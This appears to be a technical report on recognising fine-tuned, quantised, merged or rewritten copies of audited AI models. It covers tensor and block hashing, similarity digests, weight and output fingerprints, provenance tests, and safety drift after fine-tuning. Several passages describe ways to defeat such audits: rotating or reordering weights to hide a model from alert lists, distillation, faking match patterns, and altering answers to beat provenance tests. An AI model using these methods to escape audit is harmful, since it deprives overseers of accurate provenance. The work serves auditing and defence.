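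Larger weights need larger updates to change them, because the spacing between representable values doubles at each power of two. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) gives the general rule that rounding always removes an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight and sometimes removes one between 1/512 and 1/256. For example, an update of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004.

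Whether small updates add up depends on the training software. Standard practice is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights, apply the updates to that, and round only the copy used for calculation. With a master copy, the 16-bit value in the example stays the same for three updates of 0.00001 and changes on the fourth. Without one, rounding removes each of these updates, so the value never changes. Singh checked 12 openly available programs for training robot-control models, and 9 had a default or documented recipe that kept no master copy.

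Rounding doesn't preserve the file hash, though. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and fine-tuning has only a one-in-a-billion chance of changing each of them. The probability that the whole file stays identical is

(1 − 10^−9)^(7 × 10^9) ≈ e^−7 ≈ 0.0009,

or about 0.1%. Real fine-tuning changes far more weights than this.

### How many weights change

The number depends mainly on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers supplied to it. In reinforcement learning, it usually writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

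*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. But the paper counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bfloat16 values below about 0.002 are closer together than that, so the method misses some changes to small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it would treat 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although bfloat16 has more than a hundred values between them.

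A hash has no such tolerance, so an auditor needs the stricter count that Zhu and colleagues made, in which a weight is unchanged only if all its bits are:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% |
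| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Reinforcement learning | 91.7% |

Even in the last model, about 2.5 billion of the 30 billion weights changed. Singh's figures for robot-control models are near the top of the supervised range. In 40 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a median of 22% of the weights in six large tensors still matched the base model exactly. A model trained from scratch matched it in 0.1%, so almost none of the fine-tuned models' matches are due to chance.

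Researchers disagree about why reinforcement learning leaves so many weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that the model trains on text close to what it would already write, so little has to change. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) attributes it to rounding. In its experiments, about 99% of the weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit values did not change, because the updates in reinforcement learning are so small that rounding usually removes them. Miahi and Belilovsky update copies of a model over the internet by sending only the changed values, which cuts the traffic more than a hundredfold and still makes the rebuilt copy identical to the last bit.

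Zhu and colleagues also found that most of the unchanged weights began to change with a larger step size. But they argue that rounding can't fully explain why weights stay unchanged, because a master copy lets small updates accumulate. Training also seems to keep changing the same weights. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from one model but used different data. In the layer they examined, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by at least one of two runs were changed by both, against 37% to 47% expected by chance.

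Because of rounding, the share of unchanged weights is a poor measure of how much a model has learned. The same training can leave most of the weights in a 16-bit file unchanged but almost none in a 32-bit file. When Singh kept the weights in 32 bits, at most 0.2% of them stayed the same after a single training step.

The changes are also spread widely. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar proportions of changed weights in nearly every large tensor. Reinforcement learning almost never changed the normalisation tensors, though, which are small lists of weights that rescale the numbers passing through the network. *ZipLLM*, a study by Wang, Lan and colleagues of how to store models in less space, found that most changes within a single weight are in the last mantissa bits and that the sign bit hardly ever flips.

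### Adapters, separate and merged

An adapter stored beside the base model changes the model's answers but not the base file's hash, so auditors have to look for adapters separately. Adapters are easy to overlook because they are typically about 1% of the size of the base model. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,742 language-model repositories on Hugging Face for *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, an earlier version of *ZipLLM*. Of these, 388 (22%) contained adapters, which made up only 0.09% of the data.

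Merging the adapter into the weights does change the file, because the software adds a number to every weight in the tensors that the adapter covers and rounds the sums. The other tensors keep their bytes. Rounding also makes the merged model differ slightly from the base model with a separate adapter. If the adapter adds 0.00002 to the example weight of 0.0100098, the addition has an effect when the adapter is separate, but rounding removes it in the merged model.

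### Quantisation, merges and re-saving

Quantisation re-encodes every weight it covers. Suppose the weight 0.0100098 belongs to a group whose largest weight is 0.035. With the simple four-bit method described earlier, the scale is 0.035 ÷ 7 = 0.005 and the weight becomes the integer 2. Each weight takes four bits instead of sixteen, so two share a byte, and the file also stores the scales. Only tensors that the program leaves in their original format can still match the original bytes.

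The quantised file still holds much of the original's information. *QStore* (Shah, Li and Park, 2025) uses this overlap to store several precisions of a model together in up to 2.2 times less space. Exact hashes can't detect the overlap, because the shared information is encoded in different bytes.

Two different models can also produce the same quantised bytes. After the update of 0.00004, the example weight is 0.0100708, which also becomes 2. An auditor therefore can't be sure from the quantised bytes alone which original they came from, though this doesn't matter if the audit tested the quantised file itself.

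Merging two parent models by simple averaging changes a weight wherever the parents differ. The example weight is 164 in steps of 2^−14. If the other parent has 166, the average is 165, which matches neither. If both have 164, the average is also 164, so a tensor that both parents inherited unchanged from their common ancestor is unchanged in the merged model. Any layer that the merging software copies whole from one parent is also unchanged.

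Re-saving a model changes only the packaging, so the canonical tensor hashes described earlier still match.

Hashes no longer match if somebody rewrites the weights without changing what the model computes. For example, if a network multiplies a number by 0.5 and then by 0.8, doubling the first weight and halving the second gives the same result. Zhu and colleagues made two changes of this kind to real language models as part of an experiment on training. In one, they reordered the attention heads, which are units that work in parallel within a layer. In the other, they rotated the numbers in one table and adjusted the next table to compensate. The models' outputs stayed the same apart from rounding, but the hashes of the affected tensors would differ. Neither change requires training, so either would be an easy way to hide a model from an alert list.

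### Block and sector hashing

Forensic examiners also have to recognise files that someone has edited or partly overwritten. One method is to hash pieces of a file instead of the whole. Garfinkel, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *Using purpose-built functions and block hashes*, introduced the idea of a distinct sector, a piece of a disk whose contents are unlikely to exist anywhere except in copies of the same original. Young, Foster and colleagues (2012), in *Distinct Sector Hashes for Target File Detection*, describe how to search for such pieces:

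1. Cut each known file into blocks of 512 or 4,096 bytes, the sizes of sectors on older and newer disks, and store the hash of every block.
2. Read the suspect's disk sector by sector and hash each sector.
3. Look up the hashes. If a distinct block matches, the known file is, or once was, on the disk.

This works because most file systems start a file at the beginning of a sector, so the sectors line up with the blocks. It can also be very fast, because the examiner can sample the disk instead of reading all of it. Reading a million random sectors, or 0.05% of a terabyte disk, gives a 98% chance of finding four megabytes of known material.

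Most blocks are distinct. In three large collections, Young and colleagues found that the share of 4,096-byte blocks occurring only once was 99.5% for US government documents, 96.0% for software in the NSRL and 89.5% for malware. The most common block in every collection was all zeros. Another block, an internal structure of PDF files, occurred more than 200,000 times. Such blocks cause false alarms. When Garfinkel and McCarrin (2015) searched for about a million files at once, they got unexpectedly many wrong identifications from structures common to Office documents and multimedia files.

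Some repeated blocks in the malware collection appeared at the same position in different variants of one program and in none of the legitimate software. An examiner could use them to recognise a new variant whose file hash was in no database.

A derivative of a model resembles a malware variant in that somebody has modified a known original. But a malware author who patches a few instructions or adds some bytes at the end leaves most blocks intact, while training changes weights throughout the file. A 4,096-byte block holds 2,048 bfloat16 weights. If each weight has the same chance p of changing, independently of the others, the block survives with probability (1 − p)^2048. The same calculation works for other sizes:

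| Share of weights changed | 512-byte block (256 weights) | 4,096-byte block (2,048 weights) | Tensor of 16.8 million weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 × 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−94 | Practically zero |
| 1% | 7.6% | 10^−9 | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 81% | Practically zero |
| One in a billion | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% | 98% |

Miahi and Belilovsky's single step of reinforcement learning changed about 1% of the weights, which puts it in the second row. A model with eight billion weights has 3.9 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, and on these assumptions probably none of them would be unchanged after that step. Block hashing would therefore help only with edits much smaller than any of the fine-tuning runs measured above.

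Real changes tend to cluster, which leaves more blocks intact than independent changes would. If 10% of the weights changed and all of them lay in the same 10% of blocks, the other 90% of blocks would be intact. Zhu and colleagues found that changes clustered in stripes along the rows or columns of a table. Singh notes that most rows of the embedding tensor, which holds one row of weights for each token, received no gradient. A row of 4,096 weights fills two blocks, and both can stay unchanged if its token never occurs in the training data.

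Block alignment is another difficulty. If somebody adds ten bytes to a safetensors header, all the weights shift by ten bytes, so every block counted from the start of the file contains slightly different bytes. A register could avoid this by counting blocks from the start of each tensor.

Xet, the current storage system at Hugging Face, solves the problem differently. It cuts files into chunks of about 64 kilobytes at places that depend on the contents, according to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*. The software moves a small window through the file, calculates a short hash of the bytes in the window, and ends the chunk wherever this hash has a certain pattern. The same bytes therefore produce the same cuts even after they have moved. When someone edits the metadata of a GGUF file, only the changed chunks have to be uploaded, according to Hugging Face's *Xet is on the Hub*. Under the older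 system, editing a single line meant uploading and storing a second complete copy of several gigabytes, according to Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks*. But a 64-kilobyte chunk of bfloat16 data holds about 32,800 weights. If 0.01% of the weights changed independently, only 4% of chunks would stay the same, compared with 81% of the smaller blocks.

### How much data models have in common

Wang and colleagues found that of 5.69 million public model files on Hugging Face, 1.18 million were exact duplicates of others, often because users had re-uploaded popular models unchanged. A third of all repositories had at least one such file. But the duplicates were smaller than average and made up only 8.2% of the data.

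They then took a sample of 3,048 repositories and looked for repetition at four levels. All the models were full-size derivatives of Qwen, Llama, Mistral or Gemma.

| Unit | Different units in the sample | Data that repeats another unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| File | 12,465 | 3.2% |
| Layer | 96,643 | 5.4% |
| Tensor | 923,384 | 8.3% |
| Chunk | 520,551,953 | 14.8% |

Hashing smaller units finds more matches, but not many more. Over 90% of the data was in tensors that matched no other tensor, even though all the models came from four families. Although the changes cluster, they evidently leave few chunks intact.

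Some of the additional matches come from enlarged vocabularies. When developers add a few tokens, the embedding tensor gets a few new rows. The tensor's hash changes even if the old rows stay the same, but most of its chunks still match.

Quantised models are another exception. Publishers often offer one model in many quantised versions. In one repository of GGUF files for a Gemma model, removing repeated chunks reduced 191 gigabytes to 97, probably because several versions store some of their tensors in the same way. Nearly all of the repetition was in whole tensors, so matching chunks had little advantage over matching whole tensors.

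Hashing smaller units also takes more space in a register. Storing a SHA-256 hash for every 4,096-byte block of a model with eight billion weights takes about 125 megabytes, while hashes for 291 tensors take less than ten kilobytes. For most derivatives, block hashes would add little to what tensor hashes already show.

### What a match on some tensors tells an auditor

A match on a large trained tensor is very strong evidence of a common origin, because two separate training runs would practically never arrive at the same 16.8 million numbers. But the match doesn't show which model came first, or whether both were made from a third. Matches on small or simple tensors are much weaker evidence. Developers often set new normalisation weights to one, so unrelated models can both contain a tensor full of ones, much as unrelated disks contain blocks full of zeros. A register should mark any tensor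 that appears in several unrelated model families.

The pattern of matches can also suggest what somebody did to the model:

| What matches | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| All tensors, but not the file | Someone repackaged the model |
| Everything except the embedding and output tensors | Someone added tokens to the vocabulary |
| Everything except the same few tensors in each layer | Someone merged an adapter |
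| Only the normalisation tensors | Full fine-tuning, probably by reinforcement learning |
| Nothing | Quantisation, rewritten weights, or an unrelated model |

These patterns are only starting points for an investigation. A developer who knows that the auditor uses this table could produce any of them deliberately. The hashes also don't show how much a changed tensor differs from the original. To measure that, the auditor needs the original weights.

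As with shards, a partial match doesn't justify reusing findings about the whole model. Even if 290 of 291 tensors match, the other one can contain millions of changed weights. The auditor can reuse only findings about the matching tensors, such as their size or the absence of invalid numbers.

A model may be a derivative of an audited model even if none of their tensors match. A four-bit copy shares almost no bytes with the original. The same is true of a copy whose weight matrices have all been rotated, even though it gives practically the same answers as the original.

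## Can similarity digests or model fingerprints recognise a modified copy?

Forensic examiners have the same difficulty with edited documents and patched programs, which no longer match any hash set. For these they use approximate matching, which scores how similar two files are. The common tools compare bytes, so they work poorly on weight files, where training changes bytes almost everywhere. Methods made for AI models compare the weights as numbers or the models' answers, and they recognise many derivatives that share no tensor with the original.

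### Approximate matching in forensics

*Essential Characteristics of Approximate Matching Algorithms* (Singh, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of matching. Bytewise matching compares raw bytes, syntactic matching uses a file's internal structure, and semantic matching compares what a person would perceive, such as the picture in an image file. Singh also surveyed 19 American investigators and researchers. About 65% of them used approximate matching, mostly to find related documents, but nearly half of these users didn't know which technique their software applied.

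Bytewise tools summarise each file in a similarity digest and then compare the digests. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *When Similarity Digest Meets Vector Management System*, break down the best-known ones. ssdeep works as follows:

1. It chooses a typical chunk size from the file's length, so that the file will split into roughly 64 chunks.
2. It cuts the file at places that depend on the contents, using a moving window as Xet does.
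3. It hashes each chunk and keeps only six bits of the result, which it writes as one character.
4. It joins the characters into a signature. It also makes a second signature with chunks twice as large, so that it can compare files of somewhat different lengths.
5. To compare two files, it counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one signature into the other, and converts the count into a score from 0 to 100.

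Because a document's contents determine where it is cut into chunks, adding a sentence near the start changes only a chunk or two. The signature might go from "kQ7mZp2a" to "kQ7xZp2a", and the similarity score stays high.

sdhash ignores the order of a file's contents. It picks out 64-byte pieces that are unlikely to occur in other files, stores their hashes in compact tables called Bloom filters, and estimates how many pieces two files share. TLSH, which Oliver, Cheng and Chen, in *TLSH*, presented for the security company Trend Micro, doesn't look for shared pieces at all. It counts short byte patterns throughout the file, sorts them into buckets, and records whether each bucket is among the fullest quarter, the emptiest quarter or in between. Two files with similar counts get a low distance. *Trie Correcting TLSH scalability claims for large dataset malware forensics* (2025) describes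 TLSH as a standard tool in malware analysis.

Raff and Nicholas (2017), in *Lempel-Ziv Jaccard Distance, an Effective Alternative to Ssdeep and Sdhash*, measured how often ssdeep and sdhash could match a random fragment to the right file in a collection of 4,475 documents and images:

| Size of the fragment | ssdeep | sdhash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the file | 91.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 0.65% | 98.1% |
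| 1% | 0% | 57.9% |

The researchers' own digest, LZJD, matched 98.5% of the smallest fragments. This figure measures how often the digest finds the right file, but not how often it reports a match for a file unrelated to anything in the collection.

TLSH users set the balance between missed matches and false ones by choosing a maximum distance. Magonia's *Operationalizing TLSH Fuzzy Hashing* quotes Trend Micro's results. A limit of 30 detected 32.2% of related files and wrongly matched 0.00181% of unrelated ones. A limit of 100 detected 94.5% and wrongly matched 6.43%. If the same rates held, a search of two million unrelated files would return about 36 false matches at a limit of 30 and nearly 129,000 at a limit of 100.

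A digest can also match the wrong features. When Raff and Nicholas used sdhash to sort Android malware into 20 families, it was right 5.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing, because it matched material that nearly all the apps shared. Singh's survey respondents complained of a similar problem with icons and library files. The paper also cites analyses in which researchers deliberately altered files so that ssdeep or sdhash no longer recognised them, and created files that sdhash wrongly reported as similar.

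### Why similarity digests suit weight files badly

Raff and Nicholas also changed random bytes in 100 files, which resembles fine-tuning more closely than cutting out a fragment does. Changing about 0.005% of the bytes lowered typical ssdeep scores to 70. sdhash found no similarity after an average of 1.56% of the bytes had changed. LZJD tolerated the most change, with its score falling to 25 only after 11%.

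The effect should be even worse for a large model. If ssdeep splits a 16-gigabyte file into 64 chunks, each holds about 125 million weights. A single step of reinforcement learning, which changes around 1% of the weights, would change over a million in every chunk. Most of the chunk boundaries would stay in place, but nearly every character of the signature would change.

sdhash uses much smaller pieces. Its 64 bytes hold 32 bfloat16 weights, so if 1% of the weights change independently, 72% of the pieces survive. In the mildest full run of reinforcement learning described earlier, 8.3% of the weights changed, which would leave only 6% of the pieces intact. In the byte-changing test, sdhash lost all similarity when about 37% of 64-byte pieces were still intact. A weight file reaches that point when about 3% of its weights have changed. Real changes cluster, so sdhash might do somewhat better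 than this, but supervised fine-tuning usually changes over 80% of the weights. sdhash digests are also large, at about 2.5% of the file on average, which would be 400 megabytes for this model.

TLSH probably has the opposite weakness and might match an unrelated model as readily as a modified copy. Small changes scattered through a file hardly affect its overall byte statistics, so a fine-tuned copy should stay close to the original. But an unrelated model with the same number format and a similar spread of weights would have similar statistics too.

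Quantisation should defeat all three, because it re-encodes the weights in different bytes. Singh gives an equivalent example from forensics, where bytewise tools find no similarity between a text document and a PDF with the same words. To recognise a quantised model, software has to convert its bytes back into numbers before comparing the weights.

### Fingerprints made from weights

If fine-tuning changes a weight from 0.50 to 0.51, the bytes differ but the numbers are still close. Cosine similarity, a common measure of this closeness, treats each list of weights as an arrow and compares the directions. Software multiplies the two lists weight by weight, adds the products, and divides the sum by the lengths of both arrows. The result is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

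For the four-weight model used earlier, the similarity with the original is 0.9998 after fine-tuning, 0.9993 after quantisation and 0.994 after the merge. Four weights could agree this well by chance, but 16.8 million could not, because two unrelated tables of that size, with weights scattered randomly around zero, typically have a similarity within about 0.0002 of zero. A fine-tuned table can therefore change a lot and still be easy to recognise.

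The direct comparison fails if somebody reorders or rotates the weights without changing what the model computes. A fingerprint can avoid this problem by comparing combinations of weights that these changes don't affect. In the earlier example, where one weight doubles and the next halves, their product stays at 0.4. Rotating a whole table of weights and adjusting the next table to compensate also leaves their product unchanged.

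Another solution is to compare the models' activations, the numbers that pass through each network as it processes the same text. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called REEF that does this with a measure called centred kernel alignment. For each model, REEF calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of prompts, then compares the two resulting tables. Rotating a model's activations doesn't change these similarities, so its table stays the same.

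In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an old one's outputs. This is harder to detect because the new model can behave like the old one without containing any of its weights.

### Cisco's comparison of Nemotron and Qwen

Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit compares models by their architecture, their tokenizer and five signals calculated from their weights. Its ordinary scan uses the architecture data as a gate and also reports an identity score, a weighted average of only the five weight signals.

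*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the identity score on NVIDIA's Nemotron models. NVIDIA documents which of these it built on Alibaba's Qwen weights, which on Meta's Llama weights and which on its own. For each of 37 Nemotron models, the researchers counted how many of the 15 most similar models in the kit's catalogue of 184 were Qwen models. By chance, about 12% would be.

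| Documented origin of the weights | Nemotron models | Average share of Qwen models | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 7–33% |
| NVIDIA | 9 | 11.9% | 7–33% |
| Llama | 6 | 0% | 0% |

The averages follow the documented origins, and chance alone would almost never produce this order. So the weights still carry traces of their origin after NVIDIA's further training. But the result is much less useful for judging a single model, which is what an auditor usually has to do. The Qwen and NVIDIA groups have the same range, so a share of 20% could come from either. The study also didn't measure how often the kit identifies the right parent or reports a false one.

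A second company, VAIL, ran the same comparison with fingerprints from the models' outputs and a catalogue of 1,159 models. The shares of Qwen models were 28.1%, 20.4% and 3.9%, against 14.9% expected by chance. This time, the models built on NVIDIA's own weights also resembled Qwen more than expected. This may be because NVIDIA used Qwen models to write training text, which can make a model sound like Qwen even if it has no Qwen weights. Chang and colleagues couldn't rule out other explanations, such as the companies' different catalogues.

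### Model Provenance Testing

A test based on answers can work without the suspect model's weights. Auditors have used similar tests to check whether two services run the same model, but here the question is whether one model descends from the other, so the tester expects differences. There is no fixed amount of agreement that proves descent, because it depends on how heavily someone has fine-tuned the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, therefore compare the suspected parent with other models:

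1. The tester collects up to a few thousand short, random beginnings of sentences. Beginnings like "To be or not to" are useless, because almost every model continues them in the same way.
2. The tester sends each one to the suspect model and records the first token of the answer.
3. The tester does the same with the suspected parent and calculates the share of prompts on which the two models chose the same token.
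4. The tester repeats this with several control models, which should have a similar purpose to the suspected parent but can't be ancestors of the suspect.
5. For each control, a z-test compares its agreement with the parent's. The resulting p-value is the probability of the parent leading by at least this much if it were really no closer to the suspect than the control is.
6. The tester sorts the p-values and compares each with its own limit. With m controls and an overall limit of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next at most 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.
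7. The tester reports descent only if every p-value is within its limit.

Step 6 is the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Without it, the chance of at least one false result would grow with the number of comparisons.

Suppose a suspect model agrees with its suspected parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts, or 40%, and the tester has three controls:

| Control | Agreement with the suspect | p-value | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
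| A | 30% | Below 10^−14 | 0.017 |
| B | 36% | 0.0007 | 0.025 |
| C | 37.5% | 0.023 | 0.05 |

All three are within their limits, so the test is positive for descent. If the parent's agreement had been only 39%, the p-value for control C would have been 0.12 and the test would have been negative.

When the tester has no particular parent in mind, they compare the suspect model with a list of candidate parents and with controls. The test reports a candidate only if it agrees with the suspect more often than every other candidate and control does.

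Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections from Hugging Face. The first had 100 derivatives of 10 pre-trained models with one to four billion weights, and the second had 383 derivatives of 57 smaller models. With 3,000 prompts, the test found the right parent for 89% of the derivatives in the first collection and 82% in the second. Between 90% and 95% of its positive results were correct, and nearly all were correct when the researchers named one suspected parent in advance.

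On the second collection, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of parents found from 56% to 77%, but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95% to 92%. The extra prompts made smaller similarities detectable, and some of those were between models that had never shared weights. Two medical models, for example, may give similar answers because their developers used similar data. The 5% limit covers only errors from the random choice of prompts, not errors of this kind.

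The controls matter even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, 55% of positive results were correct in the first collection and less than 10% in the second, which included specialised models for medicine and programming. If someone tests a programming model against general-purpose controls, any other programming model will look like a relative. The test can also miss a real parent if one of the controls is an undisclosed descendant of it, because the parent then doesn't score clearly higher than the controls.

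The test needs few enough prompts for regular use. Nikolić and colleagues got similar accuracy from 500 prompts instead of 3,000 by choosing ones on which the known models disagree. But they assumed that whoever modified the model didn't know about the test. Someone who knew about it could alter the model's answers to hide the similarity, a problem they leave to later work.

### Model Provenance Set

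A model can have several ancestors on a register. Its developer may have merged two audited models, or fine-tuned a model that was already a derivative of another. Qiu and colleagues' method, Model Provenance Set, tries to find all of them. The software measures how far the suspect's answers are from those of every candidate and then repeats three steps:

1. It takes the candidate closest to the suspect and calculates how far that candidate is below the average distance.
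2. It shuffles the distances for each prompt among the candidates many times, and counts how often a candidate gets at least as far below the average by chance.
3. If this happens in no more than 5% of the shuffles, it moves the closest candidate into the set of likely ancestors and starts again with the rest. Otherwise it stops.

For example, if five candidates have distances of 0.55, 0.60, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, it would probably move the first two into the set and stop, because the other three distances are too close to tell apart.

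The method has a mathematical guarantee. With a 5% error limit, the set should contain every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95% of the time. In tests with two ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both in 96% of cases and had 2.1 models on average. The benchmark covered 455 models with up to three billion weights.

The guarantee holds only as the number of prompts becomes very large. Qiu and colleagues normally used 100,000, although between 15,000 and 70,000 were enough depending on the case. The guarantee covers only ancestors on the list of candidates, and it limits how often the method misses an ancestor but not how often it adds an unrelated model. The method finds exactly the right set only if every true ancestor is closer to the suspect than every unrelated candidate is, and fine-tuning doesn't always leave such a gap.

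Testing all candidates together reduces false alarms, which build up quickly when software checks them one at a time. In a test with 50 candidates, REEF apparently reported no match for only about a tenth of the models that had no parent on the list. A 4.5% chance of a false match in each comparison could produce this result. If the errors are independent, the chance of making 50 comparisons without a false match is 0.955^50, or 10%.

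### Lineage over several generations

People often fine-tune models that are already fine-tuned, and the similarity to the original fades each time. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use both weights and answers to trace such chains. (Their "attestation" is a statistical test and has nothing to do with the signed statements from secure hardware.)

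The method builds a third model that represents what fine-tuning changed. Each of its weights is the parent's starting weight, plus the parent's final weight, minus the child's weight. If a weight started at 0.10, the parent's training brought it to 0.50, and fine-tuning moved it to 0.51, the third model gets 0.10 + 0.50 − 0.51 = 0.09. The software gives all three models the same questions and converts their answers into lists of numbers. A small neural network, trained on pairs of models whose relationship is known, combines the child's list with the third model's. If the child descends from the parent, the result should resemble the parent's list.

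In families of small image classifiers, the similarity scores fell with each generation:

| Relationship to the tested model | Typical score |
| --- | --- |
| Parent | 0.83–0.88 |
| Grandparent | 0.54–0.57 |
| Great-grandparent | 0.39–0.45 |
| Unrelated | 0.00–0.20 |

For language models, the method found 97% of true relationships in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, and wrongly flagged 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs. An older method that compares only weights found about 80% of true relationships and wrongly flagged 21% to 33% of unrelated pairs. But the two families had 78 derivatives in total, far fewer than in the tests that used answers alone.

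Shang and colleagues also tested their method against attempts to hide a model's origin. Small random changes to the weights made little difference. Removing a large share of the weights made language models harder to recognise, but also made them perform much worse. Distillation hid the origin more effectively. For one image classifier, detection fell from 99% to 76% when the distilled model imitated the original fairly well, and to 36% when it imitated it poorly.

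The method needs the weights of both models, so it can't check a remote service without the provider's help. It also needs the parent's starting weights, which developers rarely publish. For the Llama tests, the researchers got around this by treating fine-tuned versions as the parents and Meta's original as the starting point.

### Lineage declared on model pages

The simplest way to find a model's parent is to read its page. Hugging Face gives uploaders a field for the base model, and many also name it in the description. Xu, Ye and colleagues collected these declarations from 2.14 million repositories and found 1.03 million links between models (*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, 2026).

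Their software searched the repositories' names, descriptions and structured fields. In a check of 417 repositories against another AI model's judgement, about 94% of the links the software found were correct, and it found about 94% of the links that existed. It did worse with models that had no declared parent, wrongly assigning one to almost a third of them.

Xu and colleagues used the links to study restrictions on harmful use. A model's licence may forbid uses such as surveillance, but the restriction stays visible only if everyone who publishes a derivative repeats it. They started from 1,916 models with such restrictions and followed 133,812 descendants. The share that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 steps away from the original model, which implies 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. At seven steps, only 9% of the models had enough public information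 to determine whether any restriction applied.

The study couldn't measure how many uploaders leave out the parent model, because it found descendants through the links that uploaders declared. But an audit finding on a model page would also depend on uploaders passing information along. If each uploader has to copy the finding by hand, it will probably disappear after a few generations, and nobody can look it up in a register if the link to the audited model is missing.

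Fingerprints can suggest a parent when a model's page gives none and show when a declared parent is implausible. Declarations give a tester a short list of candidates, which reduces false alarms, and they record which model came first.

### Error rates compared

| Method | Access to the suspect model | True relationships found | Errors in the other direction | Models in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
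| Model Provenance Testing | Answers | 82–89% | 5–10% of positive results were wrong | Over 600 |
| Model Provenance Set | Answers | All ancestors in 96% of cases (two among 50 candidates) | 2.1 models reported on average for two ancestors | 455 |
| Shang and colleagues' method | Weights | 97–99% of language-model pairs | 1–2% of unrelated pairs matched | 78 language-model derivatives |
| Model Provenance Kit | Weights | Not measured | Not measured | Catalogue of 184 |

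The error rates in the fourth column measure different things. If a method wrongly matches 2% of unrelated pairs, an auditor who compares an unrelated model with a register of 200 audited ones should expect about four false matches, even though 2% looks better than the 5% to 10% for Model Provenance Testing. Apart from some in Cisco's catalogue, the models used in these tests were also small by current standards.

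### What a positive result proves

A fingerprint match is evidence of descent, but models can also resemble each other because they share training data, a tokenizer or a teacher model. Cisco's rules therefore don't count similarity alone as proof. They require official documentation that names the parent and the method, a check of the weight files, or an authoritative third-party analysis.

A fingerprint match, like a match between tensors, does not show which model came first. Suppose an auditor has examined the chat version of a model, and somebody else has fine-tuned the same base model for legal work. The legal model may resemble the chat version far more than any unrelated control does, although neither descends from the other. To avoid mistaking one for a modified copy of the other, the auditor should include the base model and its other well-known versions among the candidates.

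When the auditor has ruled out these explanations, a positive result shows that the modified model descends from the audited one, but not that the two behave alike. In the worked example above, the test reported descent although the models chose different tokens on 60% of the prompts. The prompts were random beginnings of sentences, so a derivative that had lost its parent's safeguards could pass the test without receiving a harmful request.

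## Do audit findings still hold for a modified copy?

When a deployed model is a modified copy of one in the register, findings about the original's architecture usually still hold, as do many findings about what it knows, but findings about its safety often don't. Fine-tuning on harmless data can remove most of a model's refusals, but it can also make a model safer, and the size of the change to the weights doesn't show which has happened.

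### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Developers normally train a chat model to decline harmful requests before releasing it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that later fine-tuning can weaken these refusals by accident, even when the data is harmless.

Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*. They analysed 100 models, including widely used medical and legal fine-tunes and controlled adaptations of open models, which they compared with the originals. They used general safety benchmarks and benchmarks for particular fields. The changes were large and varied, and models frequently improved on some benchmarks and got worse on others.

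Khan and colleagues show that fine-tuning can raise or lower a score, depending on the model and the test, so an auditor cannot correct the old result by a fixed number of points. They conclude that each fine-tuned model needs its own evaluation, under conditions like those in which people will use it.

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, give figures for individual models. They took publicly available derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, and ran 15 benchmarks grouped into four scores. The table shows how many points each derivative gained or lost compared with Meta's chat model, so a plus sign is always an improvement:

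| Derivative | Avoiding harmful answers | Avoiding help with cyberattacks | Accepting harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 | −8.7 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| Abliterated | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
| code-instruct | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
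| Vikhr-Instruct | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 | −5.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |

Vikhr-Instruct improved on both safety scores. In three of the other six models, one safety score rose while the other fell. Knowledge and reasoning scores fell in all seven, by nine points on average, so an auditor can't assume that fine-tuning preserves abilities either, at least in a model this small.

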